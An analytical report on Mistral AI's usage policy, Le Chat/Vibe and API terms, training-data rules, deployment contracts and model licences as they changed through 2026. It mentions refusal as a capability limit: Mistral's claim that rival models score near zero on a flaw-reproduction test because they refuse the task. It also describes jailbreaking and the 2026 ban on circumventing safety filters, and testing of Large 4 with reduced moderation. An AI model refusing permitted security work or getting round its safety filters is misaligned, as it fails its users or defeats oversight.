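# Mistral AI's Usage Policy and Terms for Le Chat and Its API

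## What the usage policy forbids and how it has changed

Mistral AI is a Paris-based company that develops large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write, and carry out tasks on a computer. Anyone can download and run some of its models. Mistral also hosts models itself and offers them through a chat assistant and a developer platform. A usage policy of a few pages lists what people may not do with these hosted products, and the terms of service make that list part of the contract with every user. Outside raters have placed Mistral near the bottom for risk management, so these contracts are a large part of the evidence outsiders have of how it limits misuse.

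### Products and contracts

Mistral renamed its chat assistant from Le Chat to Vibe in May 2026. According to Mistral AI's *Le Chat is now Vibe*, it now has three modes: Work, for multi-step tasks across a user's apps; Code, for programmers; and Chat, the back-and-forth conversation that Le Chat users already knew. The launch announcement, Mistral AI's *Vibe gets to work* (2026), presented it as an agent that can manage an inbox, do research and draft documents. Mistral launched its developer platform as La Plateforme in late 2023 and renamed it Mistral AI Studio in October 2025, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral launches its own AI Studio for quick development*. Developers reach the models there through an API, which lets a customer's own software send text to a model and get an answer back.

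Mistral AI's *Conditions Générales de Service* (2025), in force from 6 February 2025, begins with general terms that cover all services. Additional terms follow for consumers in the European Union, paid subscriptions, La Plateforme and Le Chat, and the usage policy comes last. A user accepts all of these terms by clicking a button or by using a service. Where the general and additional terms conflict, the additional terms prevail. The right to use the services depends on compliance with the usage policy, so a user who breaks the policy also breaks the contract.

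Mistral has since reorganized its legal documents by type of customer. Mistral AI's *Legal Center* has separate sections for consumers, commercial customers and business partners. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, copied the site's list of documents, which places the usage policy among those for everyone. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) repeat that businesses must comply with the policy whenever they work on Mistral's infrastructure. The same prohibitions therefore apply to a thirteen-year-old (the minimum age) with a free account and to a bank that buys seats for its staff.

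### The prohibitions of November 2025

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), effective 28 November 2025, applies to individuals, organisations and businesses, and to everything they generate, share or access on Mistral's platform. It does not apply to models run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, or to Mistral's open models.

Mistral sets out three principles before the prohibitions. It holds that technology should be as neutral as possible. It wants to empower people, by which it means keeping the risk of abuse low while trusting users to choose controls that suit their own priorities. It also promises transparency about its models, policies and enforcement. These principles have no obvious legal effect, since they have no stated role in interpreting the rules that follow. Neutrality is also hard to reconcile with the ban on misinformation, because Mistral's staff or a classifier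 must determine what is false.

The prohibitions fall under ten headings. Under illegal activities, users must obey the law and may not generate:

- instructions or promotion for drug trafficking, or information on getting hold of illegal substances;
- content that violates other people's rights, intellectual property included;
- content related to activities with a high risk of physical harm;
- content that helps to exploit people, for instance through trafficking or sexual services.

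Mistral bans any attempt to generate child sexual abuse material, successful or not, and, under a separate heading, any intimate image of a person without the explicit consent of everyone involved. The heading on hate covers denial of the Holocaust and other genocides, harassment of any target, content that celebrates other people's suffering, and discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, disability or caste. The policy also bans threats and the glorification of violence or terrorism. Its examples of prohibited self-harm content include encouragement, graphic depictions and detailed descriptions of methods.

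The ban on fraud covers phishing, financial scams, impersonation and the misrepresentation of facts and data. The ban on misinformation covers deliberately misleading content. Its main examples are false claims about current events, health, science or the political process, and it also includes harmful conspiracy theories and falsehoods aimed at protected groups. The privacy rule is a single sentence with no examples. The tenth heading forbids professional advice "without proper qualification" in finance, law and health.

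Mistral's usage policy makes no exception for fiction, journalism, satire or research. A novelist who wants a graphic scene of self-harm has to argue that the scene does not promote self-harm, even though graphic depictions are the policy's first example of promoting it. Any short policy leaves some cases like this unclear, and in practice the company decides them at its discretion.

The policy's treatment of weapons is harder to excuse as brevity. One bullet point covers weapons development, the military and warfare, and the running of energy, transport and water systems. They appear as examples of activities with a high risk of physical harm, and the bullet is itself an example of illegal activity. If the bullet only illustrates the ban on illegal activity, a lawful arms manufacturer or an electricity company may use Le Chat freely, and the bullet adds nothing to what the law already forbids.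 If it is a separate ban, it forbids all content "related to" warfare or running a water network, including a military history essay. Mistral cannot want the second reading, because its own product page, *Mistral Vibe (formerly Le Chat)*, lists energy and utilities and the public sector among the industries it serves. Some of those customers may run the models on their own servers, where the policy doesn't apply, but it remains unclear whether the bullet restricts a utility with ordinary Le Chat accounts.

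The policy also does not single out biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A user who seeks help with a pathogen would breach it on either reading, but the same bullet and the same possible penalties would apply to a user who asks about something far less dangerous. The policy sets a fixed consequence only for child sexual abuse material.

Mistral has also made promises about its own conduct on child safety. In *Child abuse prevention*, the company joins an effort by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and All Tech Is Human to build safeguards into generative AI from the start. While developing a model, Mistral promises to keep child abuse material out of the training data, report any it finds there, and stress-test the model for its ability to produce such material. Before and after release, it promises to scan inputs and outputs, include a child-safety section in its model cards (the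 public descriptions that accompany models), and reassess models it already hosts. It also agrees to publish progress reports.

These are more specific than anything in the usage policy, and they bind the developer rather than the user. But they are weaker in form. The page has no date and no timetable for the reports, much of it only says what Mistral "will work towards", and a sentence near the end still has a placeholder instead of a link to a Thorn document.

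### Three changes of wording

The policy has changed little since early 2025, with one real addition.

| Text | Date on the policy | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| French, published February 2025 | 6 February 2024 | Bans misrepresentation of facts only "for fraudulent purposes"; has no item on third parties' rights and no exclusion for self-hosted or open models |
| English, November 2025 | 28 November 2025 | Adds content that infringes third parties' rights; drops the words about fraudulent purposes; excludes self-hosted, partner-hosted and open models |
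| Copy recorded in July 2026 | 5 May 2026 | Adds a ban on malware, on exploiting vulnerabilities and on circumventing safety filters |
| Copy captured in September 2026 | 11 June 2026 | Keeps the ban on malware and on exploiting vulnerabilities |

The date on the French text is probably a typing error. The five other parts of Mistral AI's file are all dated 6 February 2025, and the company's legal team signed the file two days later. Mistral AI's *Terms of service* for people who reach its models through cloud providers, in a copy stored in October 2024, also suggests an error. It lists the company's other contracts at the time (terms of use, API terms, Le Chat terms and a data processing agreement) but no usage policy. The omission is weak evidence, since the list only served to tell cloud customers which documents did not bind them, but it fits a policy introduced in 2025 better than one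 already eight months old. The cloud terms had their own very general rules of conduct, which prohibited unlawful use, harm to third parties or to Mistral, and use of a model to get round its intended limitations.

The November item on third parties' rights changed little in substance, because the general terms of February 2025 already forbade users to violate those rights. Dropping the words "for fraudulent purposes" could matter more. Read literally, the newer text covers a sales brochure that overstates a product's results, even if no one intended to defraud anyone. But the example still appears under a heading about fraud, and a court might well take that heading into account when interpreting it.

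In 2026 Mistral added a clause on computer security. It forbids users to compromise the security of Mistral, its products or any third party, which includes "creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities", or to try to get round security protections and AI safety filters. ConductAtlas' *Security Violations and Circumvention Prohibition* quotes the clause from a stored copy of the policy, though software writes the tracker's summaries without human review. The November 2025 policy has no such clause. Under that policy, a user who wrote malware would have breached only the general ban on illegal activity, or the ban on fraud if the malware served a scam. The version that ConductAtlas captured on 11 September 2026 has the same words on malware and vulnerabilities.

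Since at least February 2025, Mistral's general terms had forbidden users to bypass security or moderation mechanisms, or to run vulnerability and penetration tests on the services. The ban also appears in Mistral AI's *Warunki świadczenia usług* (2025), the Polish terms of September 2025, and in later consumer terms. Jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model produces what its safeguards should stop, was therefore already a breach before 2026. That year, Mistral added the ban to the one document that consumers and businesses share, and extended protection to third parties' systems.

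ConductAtlas points out that the clause has no exception for authorised security research. Mistral's own page for Vibe shows the product helping with such work. In a sample conversation, an engineer says the company's red team, staff who attack its systems to find weak spots, has stolen credentials from a cloud service, and asks how they did it. Vibe sets out the likely attack in four steps and then writes the fix. This is probably within the rules, because Vibe explains the attack rather than carrying it out. But a professional tester who used Vibe to exploit the flaw, even with the owner's permission, would breach the clause as written. So would a researcher who probed Vibe's safety filters to report weaknesses to Mistral, though outsiders have reason to check those safeguards.

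Most of the other prohibitions concern the content a user may generate, promote or depict, but Vibe can also take actions. New consumer terms took effect for users outside Europe on 28 May 2026, the day Vibe launched. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Terms of Service* (2026), the earlier terms let Mistral retrieve, process and store data from an outside service that a user connects, such as an email account, and the new terms also let it modify, delete and transmit that data at the user's request. The usage policy's general bans on illegal activity and fraud would cover an agent that a user sends to do harm. The policy does not address an agent that deletes the wrong files through its own mistake, which the new terms handle by making the user responsible for the actions requested.

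### Monitoring, penalties and notice

Mistral reserves the right to monitor use by automated means but does not promise to do so, and the contracts set no standard for how much misuse the monitoring should catch. According to Data Phoenix's *Mistral has released batch and moderation APIs*, Mistral moderates Le Chat with the same classifier it began offering to developers in November 2024. The classifier sorts text in 11 languages into nine categories, including hate, violence, self-harm, and dangerous and criminal content.

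Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026), effective 7 April 2026, also allow the company to review, remove or block a user's data where it breaks the law, the terms or the policy. Under the terms, automated tools support human review and do not replace it "where required by law", which leaves open how much human review takes place beyond the legal minimum.

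The penalties are temporary suspension or permanent closure of the account and, where appropriate, a report to the authorities. Mistral says it will report actual or suspected child sexual abuse material and terminate the account, while it says only that it may report other illegal activity.

How much warning a user gets depends on where they live. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* (2025) allows the company to suspend an account immediately, and users who think the suspension is a mistake can appeal by email. Consumers in the European Economic Area get advance notice where possible and a chance to fix the breach, unless it calls for immediate termination or cannot be fixed.

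Consumers outside the EU and business customers on Mistral's infrastructure must also promptly report any prohibited content they come across. The European consumer terms of April 2026 only invite users to report it. Mistral seems unlikely to enforce the duty, since it would first have to show that a user had recognised the content as prohibited. Mistral AI's reporting form, *Report Content*, asks anyone who reports a private chat to share it first.

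Mistral also has discretion over notice of new rules. It may update the usage policy on its website and invites users to check it often. European consumers get thirty days' notice of changes to the terms that are expected to materially affect them. Business customers get the same notice of material updates to the additional terms. Under the November 2025 text, they could also object to an update that seriously harmed them and keep the old additional terms for up to a year. According to ConductAtlas, Mistral narrowed the right to object in its commercial terms of 25 September 2026. Mistral first decides whether a new prohibition, such as the malware clause, counts as material.

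Mistral AI does not appear to publish any enforcement figures, such as counts of suspended accounts, user reports or referrals to the police. It does collect some of this data, since its reporting form mentions anonymised statistics on the reports it receives. Its help page on the EU law covering online platforms and other intermediaries, *How does Mistral comply with the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, gives contact points for authorities and users and explains how to report content.

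Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, has published a report under the same law on content moderation at Claude.ai from May to December 2025, using the European Commission's templates. Anthropic says only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act, so the lack of an equivalent report from Mistral does not by itself show a breach, though it does fall short of Mistral's stated principle of transparency about enforcement. Without figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral closes ten accounts a year or ten thousand, so they cannot judge how much the prohibitions change behaviour.

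### A question about ibuprofen

The scope of the professional advice clause depends heavily on interpretation. For example, a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure might ask Le Chat whether he can also take ibuprofen. Mistral AI's policy forbids using its products "to provide professional advice without proper qualification", and its health examples range from diagnoses and treatment suggestions to "any form of health-related guidance".

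On a narrow reading, the man has not breached the clause, because he is asking for advice rather than providing it. The clause is then aimed at people who pass off a model's answers as expertise, such as an unqualified person who runs a paid health service on top of Le Chat. On a broad reading, he breaches the clause by seeking health guidance from a product with no medical qualification, and so does anyone who asks it how much water to drink in hot weather.

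The consumer terms support the narrow reading. In them, Mistral AI tells European consumers not to substitute outputs for professional advice, including medical advice, and to check an answer before relying on it. This warning would make little sense if users weren't allowed to ask for such information. However, the classifier behind Le Chat has categories for health, finance and law, so Mistral could identify these conversations. Classifying a conversation doesn't mean refusing to answer, and the company may use the categories only to add a caution or to leave the choice to its business customers.

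Even the narrow reading would, oddly, cover the man if he passed the answer on to his sister, who takes the same tablets, because he would be offering a treatment suggestion without being qualified. A pharmacy chain that answers the same question through its own chatbot employs qualified pharmacists, but perhaps none of them sees the answer before the customer does. The policy does not specify whether the company must be qualified or a qualified person must check each reply.

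## When Mistral may train on what users type

Whether Mistral may train its models on a user's inputs and outputs has depended on the user's plan, the date, and whether the user rated the answer. In Mistral's terms, inputs include the user's questions and any documents he uploads, and outputs are the model's replies. If a man asking Le Chat about ibuprofen mentions that he has high blood pressure, that health information is part of his input.

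### The terms of February 2025

Under the terms that took effect on 6 February 2025, Mistral AI trained on the inputs and outputs of people who used Le Chat for free, and the terms mentioned no way to refuse. It also trained on the data of subscribers to Le Chat Pro, the paid plan for individuals, until they opted out in their settings. It did not train on data from Team and Enterprise, the plans for organisations, unless the customer agreed.

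Mistral trained on the data of developers who used La Plateforme for free. It promised paying customers that it would use their data only to provide and moderate the service.

Mistral AI's *Politique de confidentialité* (2025), the privacy policy of the same date, set out how long the company kept data. Mistral kept API inputs and outputs for thirty days after the answer to check them for abuse. It kept Le Chat conversations in identifiable form until the user deleted the account. Mistral promised to make "commercially reasonable" efforts to de-identify free users' data before training on it. That might remove a patient's name, but it would not protect a company's unpublished sales figures.

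Paying API customers could also ask for zero data retention, under which Mistral kept inputs and outputs only as long as it took to produce the answer, unless the law required it to keep them longer. Customers had to give a legitimate reason, but the terms did not define "legitimate", and Mistral could refuse at its sole discretion.

Mistral's discretion over who gets zero data retention affects safety as well as privacy. Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), in force from 12 March 2026, allows the company to monitor its APIs for abuse unless the customer has zero data retention. Mistral therefore has good reason to ask who wants the option and why.

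### The licence and the thumbs

Users own their inputs and outputs, so Mistral needs their permission to use them. Under the February 2025 terms, users granted Mistral a worldwide, free and irrevocable licence. It let Mistral use the data to provide the service until the subscription ended, and for training as long as the intellectual property rights in the data lasted. For copyrighted text in the EU, those rights last until seventy years after the author's death.

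Mistral gives no reason for the difference, but there is an obvious technical one. The company can delete a conversation from its servers, but it cannot easily remove what a model has learned from it. If the licence ended with the account, Mistral might have to retrain or withdraw a model whenever a user left. The privacy policy similarly warns that users' rights have technical limits where training is concerned.

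Mistral later softened the licence for consumers. In its November 2025 terms for people outside the EU, it dropped the word "irrevocable" and limited the licence to the time needed for its purpose. The European consumer terms of April 2026 have the same limit. Businesses, which often have more confidential material to lose than individuals do, still grant a stronger licence. ConductAtlas' *Training Data License and Opt-Out Carve-Outs* quotes commercial terms captured in May 2026, in which the training licence is "perpetual, irrevocable".

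Mistral has a separate rule for feedback. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, it may use the rating, the input and the output to improve its models. The February 2025 privacy policy contradicted itself on whose feedback this covered. In it, Mistral promised not to train on the feedback of Team and Enterprise customers, or of Pro users who had opted out, but also said that it used the feedback of anyone who clicked. Mistral AI's *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?*, in a copy from 14 November 2026, applies the feedback rule to every plan. Users who don't want their feedback used can only avoid rating answers.

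### The complaint to the CNIL

In February 2025 a lawyer complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, about the free version of Le Chat. The French news site L'Informé reported the complaint, and *Mistral AI Faces Lawsuit Over Personal Data Breach* repeats its report without naming the lawyer. The headline is misleading because this was a complaint to a regulator rather than a lawsuit, and it was about training rather than a leak. OECD's *Mistral AI Faces Data Privacy Controversy Over Chatbot ‘Le Chat’* (2025) lists the complaint in a database of AI incidents under 11 February.

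The lawyer argued that Mistral automatically trained on free users' conversations and let only paying users refuse. Mistral replied that it had always let users opt out.

EU data protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for any use of personal data, and the dispute concerns two of these bases. The first is consent, which the company must get before using the data. The second is legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without asking if it has a genuine interest, needs the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Mistral relies on legitimate interest for training. People therefore have a right to object on grounds that relate to their own situation, and Mistral must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

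Under this law, both sides could have been right about the facts. The February privacy policy listed the right to object, and free users could do so by email, by letter or through the help centre. Mistral had also built a switch that made refusing easy but, as far as its terms showed, only Pro subscribers had it. A free user who read only the terms would have concluded that there was no choice. If Mistral's reply referred to the email route, it was accurate but did not answer the complaint about unequal treatment. If free users did have a switch at the time, Mistral's terms omitted it.

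Some privacy campaigners go further and argue that companies should ask for consent before they train on personal data. The Vienna-based group noyb filed a complaint accusing Meta of offering only a right to object when it should have relied on consent. But CNIL (2025), in its summary of a consultation on legitimate interest, cites a European Data Protection Board opinion on personal data in AI models. The opinion accepts legitimate interest as a possible basis for training, to be judged case by case. The complaint against Mistral could succeed without the consent argument, because a company that relies on legitimate interest must still make it easy to object.

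The CNIL does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. Mistral changed its terms, though it is unclear whether the complaint was the reason. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), effective 28 November 2025, describes an account setting for objecting to training, and the consumer terms of the same date extend the opt-out to free plans.

### How Team accounts lost their exemption

Free users gained an opt-out in 2025, and Team customers lost their default protection from training in 2026. The table shows whether Mistral trains on inputs and outputs under each plan, leaving aside feedback and the other exceptions.

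| Plan | February 2025 | November 2025 | April to July 2026 | September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Le Chat (Vibe) | Yes; terms mention no opt-out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out |
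| Team | No, unless the customer agrees | No | Mistral's texts conflict | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Enterprise | No, unless the customer agrees | No | No, unless the customer agrees | No, unless the customer agrees |
| Free API | Yes; terms mention no opt-out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Paid API | No | No | No, but Mistral removed the promise from its privacy policy on 27 July | Customers can opt out; default not stated |

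Team plans probably lost their default exclusion from training on 8 April 2026. The privacy policy of November 2025 excluded Team, Enterprise and the paid API. The version effective 8 April, in a copy stored by ConductAtlas, excludes only Enterprise and the paid API. The commercial terms captured on 11 May list Team with the free and Pro plans as products whose data Mistral uses for training unless the customer has opted out.

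Mistral's help pages contradicted this for months. *Privacy*, a developer page captured on 28 May, said that Mistral did not train on Pro, Team or Enterprise conversations by default, which was wrong even for Pro. By 13 June, one help page exempted only Enterprise, but on 4 July another, *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used*, still listed Team customers as opted out by default. A copy of that page from 2 September exempts only Enterprise.

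From 8 April until at least 4 July, a help page on Mistral's site listed Team customers as exempt from training, although the privacy policy no longer exempted them and, by May at the latest, the contract included them. The contract would normally carry more weight than a help page, though a customer who had relied on the help page would have a fair complaint. None of these texts gives the date on which Mistral changed the setting inside customers' accounts, or indicates whether older accounts kept the previous one, so an organisation on the Team plan has to check its own settings.

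Paying API customers also face more uncertainty than they did in 2025. On 27 July 2026 Mistral deleted the sentence in its privacy policy that excluded Enterprise and the paid API from training. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Privacy Policy* (2026) notes that the new policy does not state that Mistral now trains on their data. Mistral still promises on its help pages not to train on Enterprise data by default. For the API, the July help page said that Mistral opted out customers on the paid Scale plan by default, but the September version does not. By November Mistral was telling pay-as-you-go customers only that they had "the right to opt out at any time". They would hardly need that right if Mistral never trained on their data, so it may train on some customers' data unless they opt out.

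According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* (2026), a machine-written summary, Mistral's terms of 5 August make training depend on each product's default setting, which customers have to look up elsewhere. The data processing addendum, which governs personal data that business customers send, changed on 27 July. As quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Data Processing Addendum* (2026), it allows Mistral to train unless the customer "is or has opted-out of training". The "is" presumably covers customers whom Mistral opts out by default.

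These commercial terms now matter to every API user because the consumer terms have excluded the API since 5 August, according to ConductAtlas (2026). ConductAtlas also reports that Mistral narrowed the right to object in September, so a business that dislikes a material change to the commercial terms can only stop using the service before the change takes effect.

In its July privacy policy, Mistral also widened the definition of an input to include data it reaches through services a user has connected, and deleted its promise not to train on data from those services. This particularly affects Vibe, which can manage an inbox. On a plain reading, the emails Vibe opens to draft a reply are now inputs. If a Pro user has left training on, Mistral may therefore train on messages from people who have never used its products. Mistral promised on its developer page in May not to train on such data.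 It may still follow that practice, but its privacy policy no longer commits it to do so.

### What an opt-out does not cover

Mistral may train on some data even when a customer has opted out. The commercial terms captured in May 2026 make exceptions for feedback, content that automated moderation flags or a user reports, anything agreed in an individual order, and experimental models. The consumer terms also make exceptions for feedback and flagged content.

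The exception for flagged content is the most closely connected to safety. Real examples of misuse help improve a moderation filter, and a user who tries to generate prohibited material has a weak claim to keep the attempt out of the training data. But classifiers make mistakes, and a hospital's notes on a patient who self-harms or a lawyer's file on a violent crime could trigger the filter even though no one broke a rule. As ConductAtlas notes, Mistral's systems trigger this exception without any choice by the customer, and the resulting licence is irrevocable. Mistral could keep most of the safety benefit by using flagged business data only to train its safeguards, but the commercial terms allow it to train its models generally on that data.

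The experimental models carry the prefix "labs" in Mistral AI Studio. Under the clause ConductAtlas quotes, a customer's ordinary opt-outs do not apply to these models, and only zero data retention prevents training. In August, Mistral extended the category to "Preview" models. Mistral's April 2026 terms bar consumers in the European Economic Area from using Labs models.

### One confidential document on three accounts

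Suppose a finance manager wants a summary of a draft agreement to buy a competitor. The draft names the target and the price, and neither is public.

If she had used a free account in February 2025, Mistral would have trained on the draft unless she objected. De-identification might have removed the names of the people in it, but the price would probably have remained. In November 2026 she can switch training off before she uploads the file. If she forgets, switching it off later stops future use but doesn't undo past training. A model is unlikely to repeat a single document, but she has no way to check, and she may already have broken a duty of confidence to the other company. On any of these accounts, Mistral's terms make the customer responsible for having permission to share the file.

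On a Team account, the same upload stayed out of training by default in 2025. In November 2026, Mistral may train on it unless someone has switched training off. A firm that chose the plan in 2025 for its privacy could easily miss the change.

Mistral's 2025 terms ruled out training on the draft if her company's own software sent it through a paid API account. Mistral would have kept the text for thirty days, or only for the time needed to answer if it had granted her company zero data retention. In November 2026 her company should check the API setting, even if it has already opted out in Vibe, because the two settings are separate. If her company used Mistral's models through a cloud provider, it would share no data with Mistral.

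If she clicks thumbs up on the summary in Vibe, Mistral may train on the draft even if her company has opted out.

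## What binds API customers and people who run the models themselves

Mistral's usage policy applies only on the company's own platform, but many customers run its models elsewhere. Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Anyone who has the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, can run it without Mistral's involvement. A customer can therefore use the same model in four ways.

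| Route | Contract | Does the usage policy apply? | What Mistral can see | What Mistral can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's API | Commercial and additional terms | Yes | Inputs and outputs, which it can monitor unless the customer has zero data retention | It can suspend or close the account |
| Cloud partner | Mistral's partner terms and the partner's own | No, except for audio products | Only data that reaches it through a support request | It can suspend or end access |
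| Customer's own servers | An order form with Mistral's self-hosting terms | No, except for audio products | Usage counts and the results of a yearly audit | It can demand the destruction of unauthorised copies |
| Downloaded weights | The licence alone | No | Nothing | Almost nothing in practice |

Anyone can download Large 4, but running it takes expensive hardware. The standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 chips, according to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026). A company or a government can afford them, and others can rent the machines.

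### What an API customer agrees to

Under the general terms of February 2025, Mistral AI requires API customers to obey the law, including export controls and sanctions. Customers may not reverse-engineer the services, extract the models, present an output as the work of a human, or buy or sell API keys. The ban on trading keys supports enforcement, since a customer whose account is closed could otherwise buy someone else's key.

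The same terms make customers pay for much of the harm their products cause. If a pharmacy chain's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice about ibuprofen and the patient sues Mistral, the chain must cover Mistral's damages and legal fees. This applies to any claim related to a product the customer built on the models, even if the customer broke no rule. In return, Mistral covers customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, except claims that arise from the customer's own inputs or from fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's data).

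Mistral limited its liability to the customer to twelve months' fees or €100, whichever was higher. The commercial terms of September 2026, as quoted by ConductAtlas, cap each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The patient has signed neither contract, so the caps do not limit what he can claim. But the indemnity moves the cost of his claim from Mistral to the pharmacy. This gives the pharmacy a strong reason to test its chatbot and weakens Mistral's financial reason to make the underlying model safer.

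Mistral supplies output filters for some services and lets customers switch them off. A customer who does so becomes solely responsible for what the model generates, and still may not generate anything the usage policy forbids.

Mistral can also suspend an account when continued use could cause risk or harm to anyone, even if the customer has broken no rule. This is probably its most useful safety power over API customers, because it covers dangers that the policy's short list leaves out. However, Mistral can use this power only if it notices the danger, and it does not monitor customers with zero data retention for abuse.

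### Through a cloud partner

Companies that already rent computing from a large cloud provider often use Mistral's models through that provider. In its cloud terms, as archived in October 2024, Mistral AI told these customers that it had "zero access" to their infrastructure and never trained on their data. It said it saw their data only if they asked for technical help and granted access.

Those terms defined filters as automatic mechanisms, such as moderation prompts, that screen offensive, inappropriate or illicit content out of the model's answers. Mistral promised to make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent such answers. If a customer switched the filters off, that promise no longer applied and the customer was solely responsible for the use of the outputs. The terms also required customers to add any relevant moderation prompt of their own, especially if they had switched the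 filters off.

Mistral could tell the cloud provider to suspend a customer who broke the terms or raised an immediate security concern. But without access to prompts or outputs, it would have to learn of misuse from the provider, a victim or the press.

Mistral protected its unpublished weights much more carefully. Cloud customers with access to them had to restrict that access to named employees, keep every copy on the provider's servers, and report a security incident within 24 hours. Mistral watermarked each copy so that an independent expert could trace a leak to its source. These rules have some safety value, since a person who steals the weights can remove the model's safeguards. But they mainly protect a trade secret, and Mistral gives away the weights of its largest model.

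The current version, Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), keeps the same basic arrangement, in which Mistral has no access to customers' data and customers who turn off filters are responsible for the results. This version also adds the power to suspend access if continued use could harm anyone.

Some partners use other contracts. NVIDIA's page for an earlier Mistral model, *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b* (2026), lists NVIDIA's trial terms for the service and Mistral's licence for the model. Any detailed rules on misuse for developers who try the model there have to come from NVIDIA.

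### What the exclusion clause leaves out

In November 2025, Mistral AI added a sentence to its usage policy that exempts products on a customer's or partner's infrastructure and "our open-source AI models and products". The June 2026 revision did not change that sentence. According to ConductAtlas, Mistral changed three others, including one that had promised to investigate reports promptly. Mistral now promises to take "the necessary measures as soon as possible".

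Read literally, the exclusion of open models exempts Large 4 from the policy even on Mistral's own API, because Large 4 has open weights. Mistral surely means to exclude only copies that run outside its platform, since the policy otherwise covers everything on the platform and Mistral's additional terms require API customers to comply with it. But the sentence does not limit the exclusion to those copies, and a customer accused of misuse could rely on the literal wording.

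Where the usage policy doesn't apply, Mistral's other contracts impose only parts of it. The partner terms of May 2026 forbid use that violates "any of our policies", but this phrase probably doesn't include the usage policy, whose own wording excludes partner-hosted models. The partner terms also have a separate clause that applies the usage policy to audio products, including voice cloning. Mistral AI would hardly need that clause if the general phrase already included the policy.

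Audio products are an exception. In the self-hosting terms of 25 March 2026, Mistral AI (2026) also requires customers who run audio products on their own servers to follow the usage policy, and forbids them to impersonate others or clone a voice without explicit consent. The November 2025 version had no such clause. Mistral can therefore apply the policy to self-hosted products, and has chosen to do so for audio but not for text, code or images.

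For other products, the self-hosting terms mostly protect Mistral's revenue and its weights. Customers with a usage limit, such as a number of seats, must report their usage every quarter. Mistral may audit a customer once a year, with ten business days' notice, and can inspect its premises and computer systems. If Mistral finds unauthorised use, it can charge the unpaid fees or order the destruction of unauthorised copies. The terms do not require anyone to look for dangerous use, though an auditor could come across evidence of it.

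The rules with the most safety content come from the EU AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that their misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. Under its additional terms, Mistral AI can require customers who use such a model to cooperate on safety measures and report serious incidents within 48 hours. It can also withdraw the model if the risk becomes unacceptable. The 2026 terms for partners and self-hosting customers include these rules, so they also apply when the models run on other companies' servers. The rules cover only models that Mistral itself classifies as carrying systemic risk, and they do not bind people who simply download the weights.

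Customers may not report a serious incident to the authorities themselves unless the law requires it. This rule could work against safety, because a customer who thinks Mistral is playing down an incident would break the contract by going to the regulator voluntarily. Mistral does have a reasonable interest in a single reporting channel, since it has its own legal duty to report and duplicate accounts could cause confusion.

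### Defence customers

The usage policy lists weapons development, the military and warfare among its examples of prohibited content, though whether that bans lawful military work is unclear. Mistral does have defence customers. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defence company, to develop models that interpret images and instructions and choose actions for military systems. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces access to Mistral's models and services.

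The ministry said the tools would run on French infrastructure. If that means the ministry's own servers, the usage policy does not apply, so there is no conflict. If it includes Mistral's data centres in France, Mistral would be hosting military work that its policy appears to forbid, unless the agreement overrides the policy. Most of the work seems more likely to run on the ministry's own servers, because defence ministries usually want to keep sensitive data on machines they control.

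Before Mistral published Large 4's weights, it let cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities test the model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities", according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*. Mistral did not name the authorities or give the terms they agreed to. The public preview ran in Mistral's own data centres. If these testers used the same servers, Mistral relaxed its safeguards on the one form of access its usage policy covers.

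Mistral has a serious argument for the exclusion. Security defenders often have to reproduce a flaw to prove it is real, and Mistral reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on one test of this skill because they refuse the task. Mistral presents open weights as a way for organisations to do security work "under their own policies", so the exclusion clause is part of what it is selling.

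Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that some customers already use Large 4 for automated penetration testing, in which agents look for ways into the customer's own applications. The usage policy's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities protects Mistral and third parties, so a company that uses the API to attack only its own software probably complies. The policy doesn't bind a company that runs the model on its own servers, or an intruder who runs it to attack someone else's systems.

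### What the licences restrict

A person who downloads the weights agrees only to the licence. Mistral has changed licences several times, and the changes have all concerned business use.

| Model | Release | Licence | Limit on business use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Codestral | May 2024 | Non-Production License | No commercial activity |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Research License | Non-commercial research only |
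| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Modified MIT | Exceptions for companies with large revenue |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Companies that sell access to hosted models need a separate licence |

Mistral AI's *Model weights* describes Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, as permitting use "without any constraints". Mistral moved away from it for Codestral, a model for writing code. The new licence, as quoted in Willison's *Codestral* (2024), allowed only testing, research, personal use and evaluation outside live products. Mistral said it made the change because other companies were building high-margin products on its models, sometimes without contributing to its own success, research or independence.

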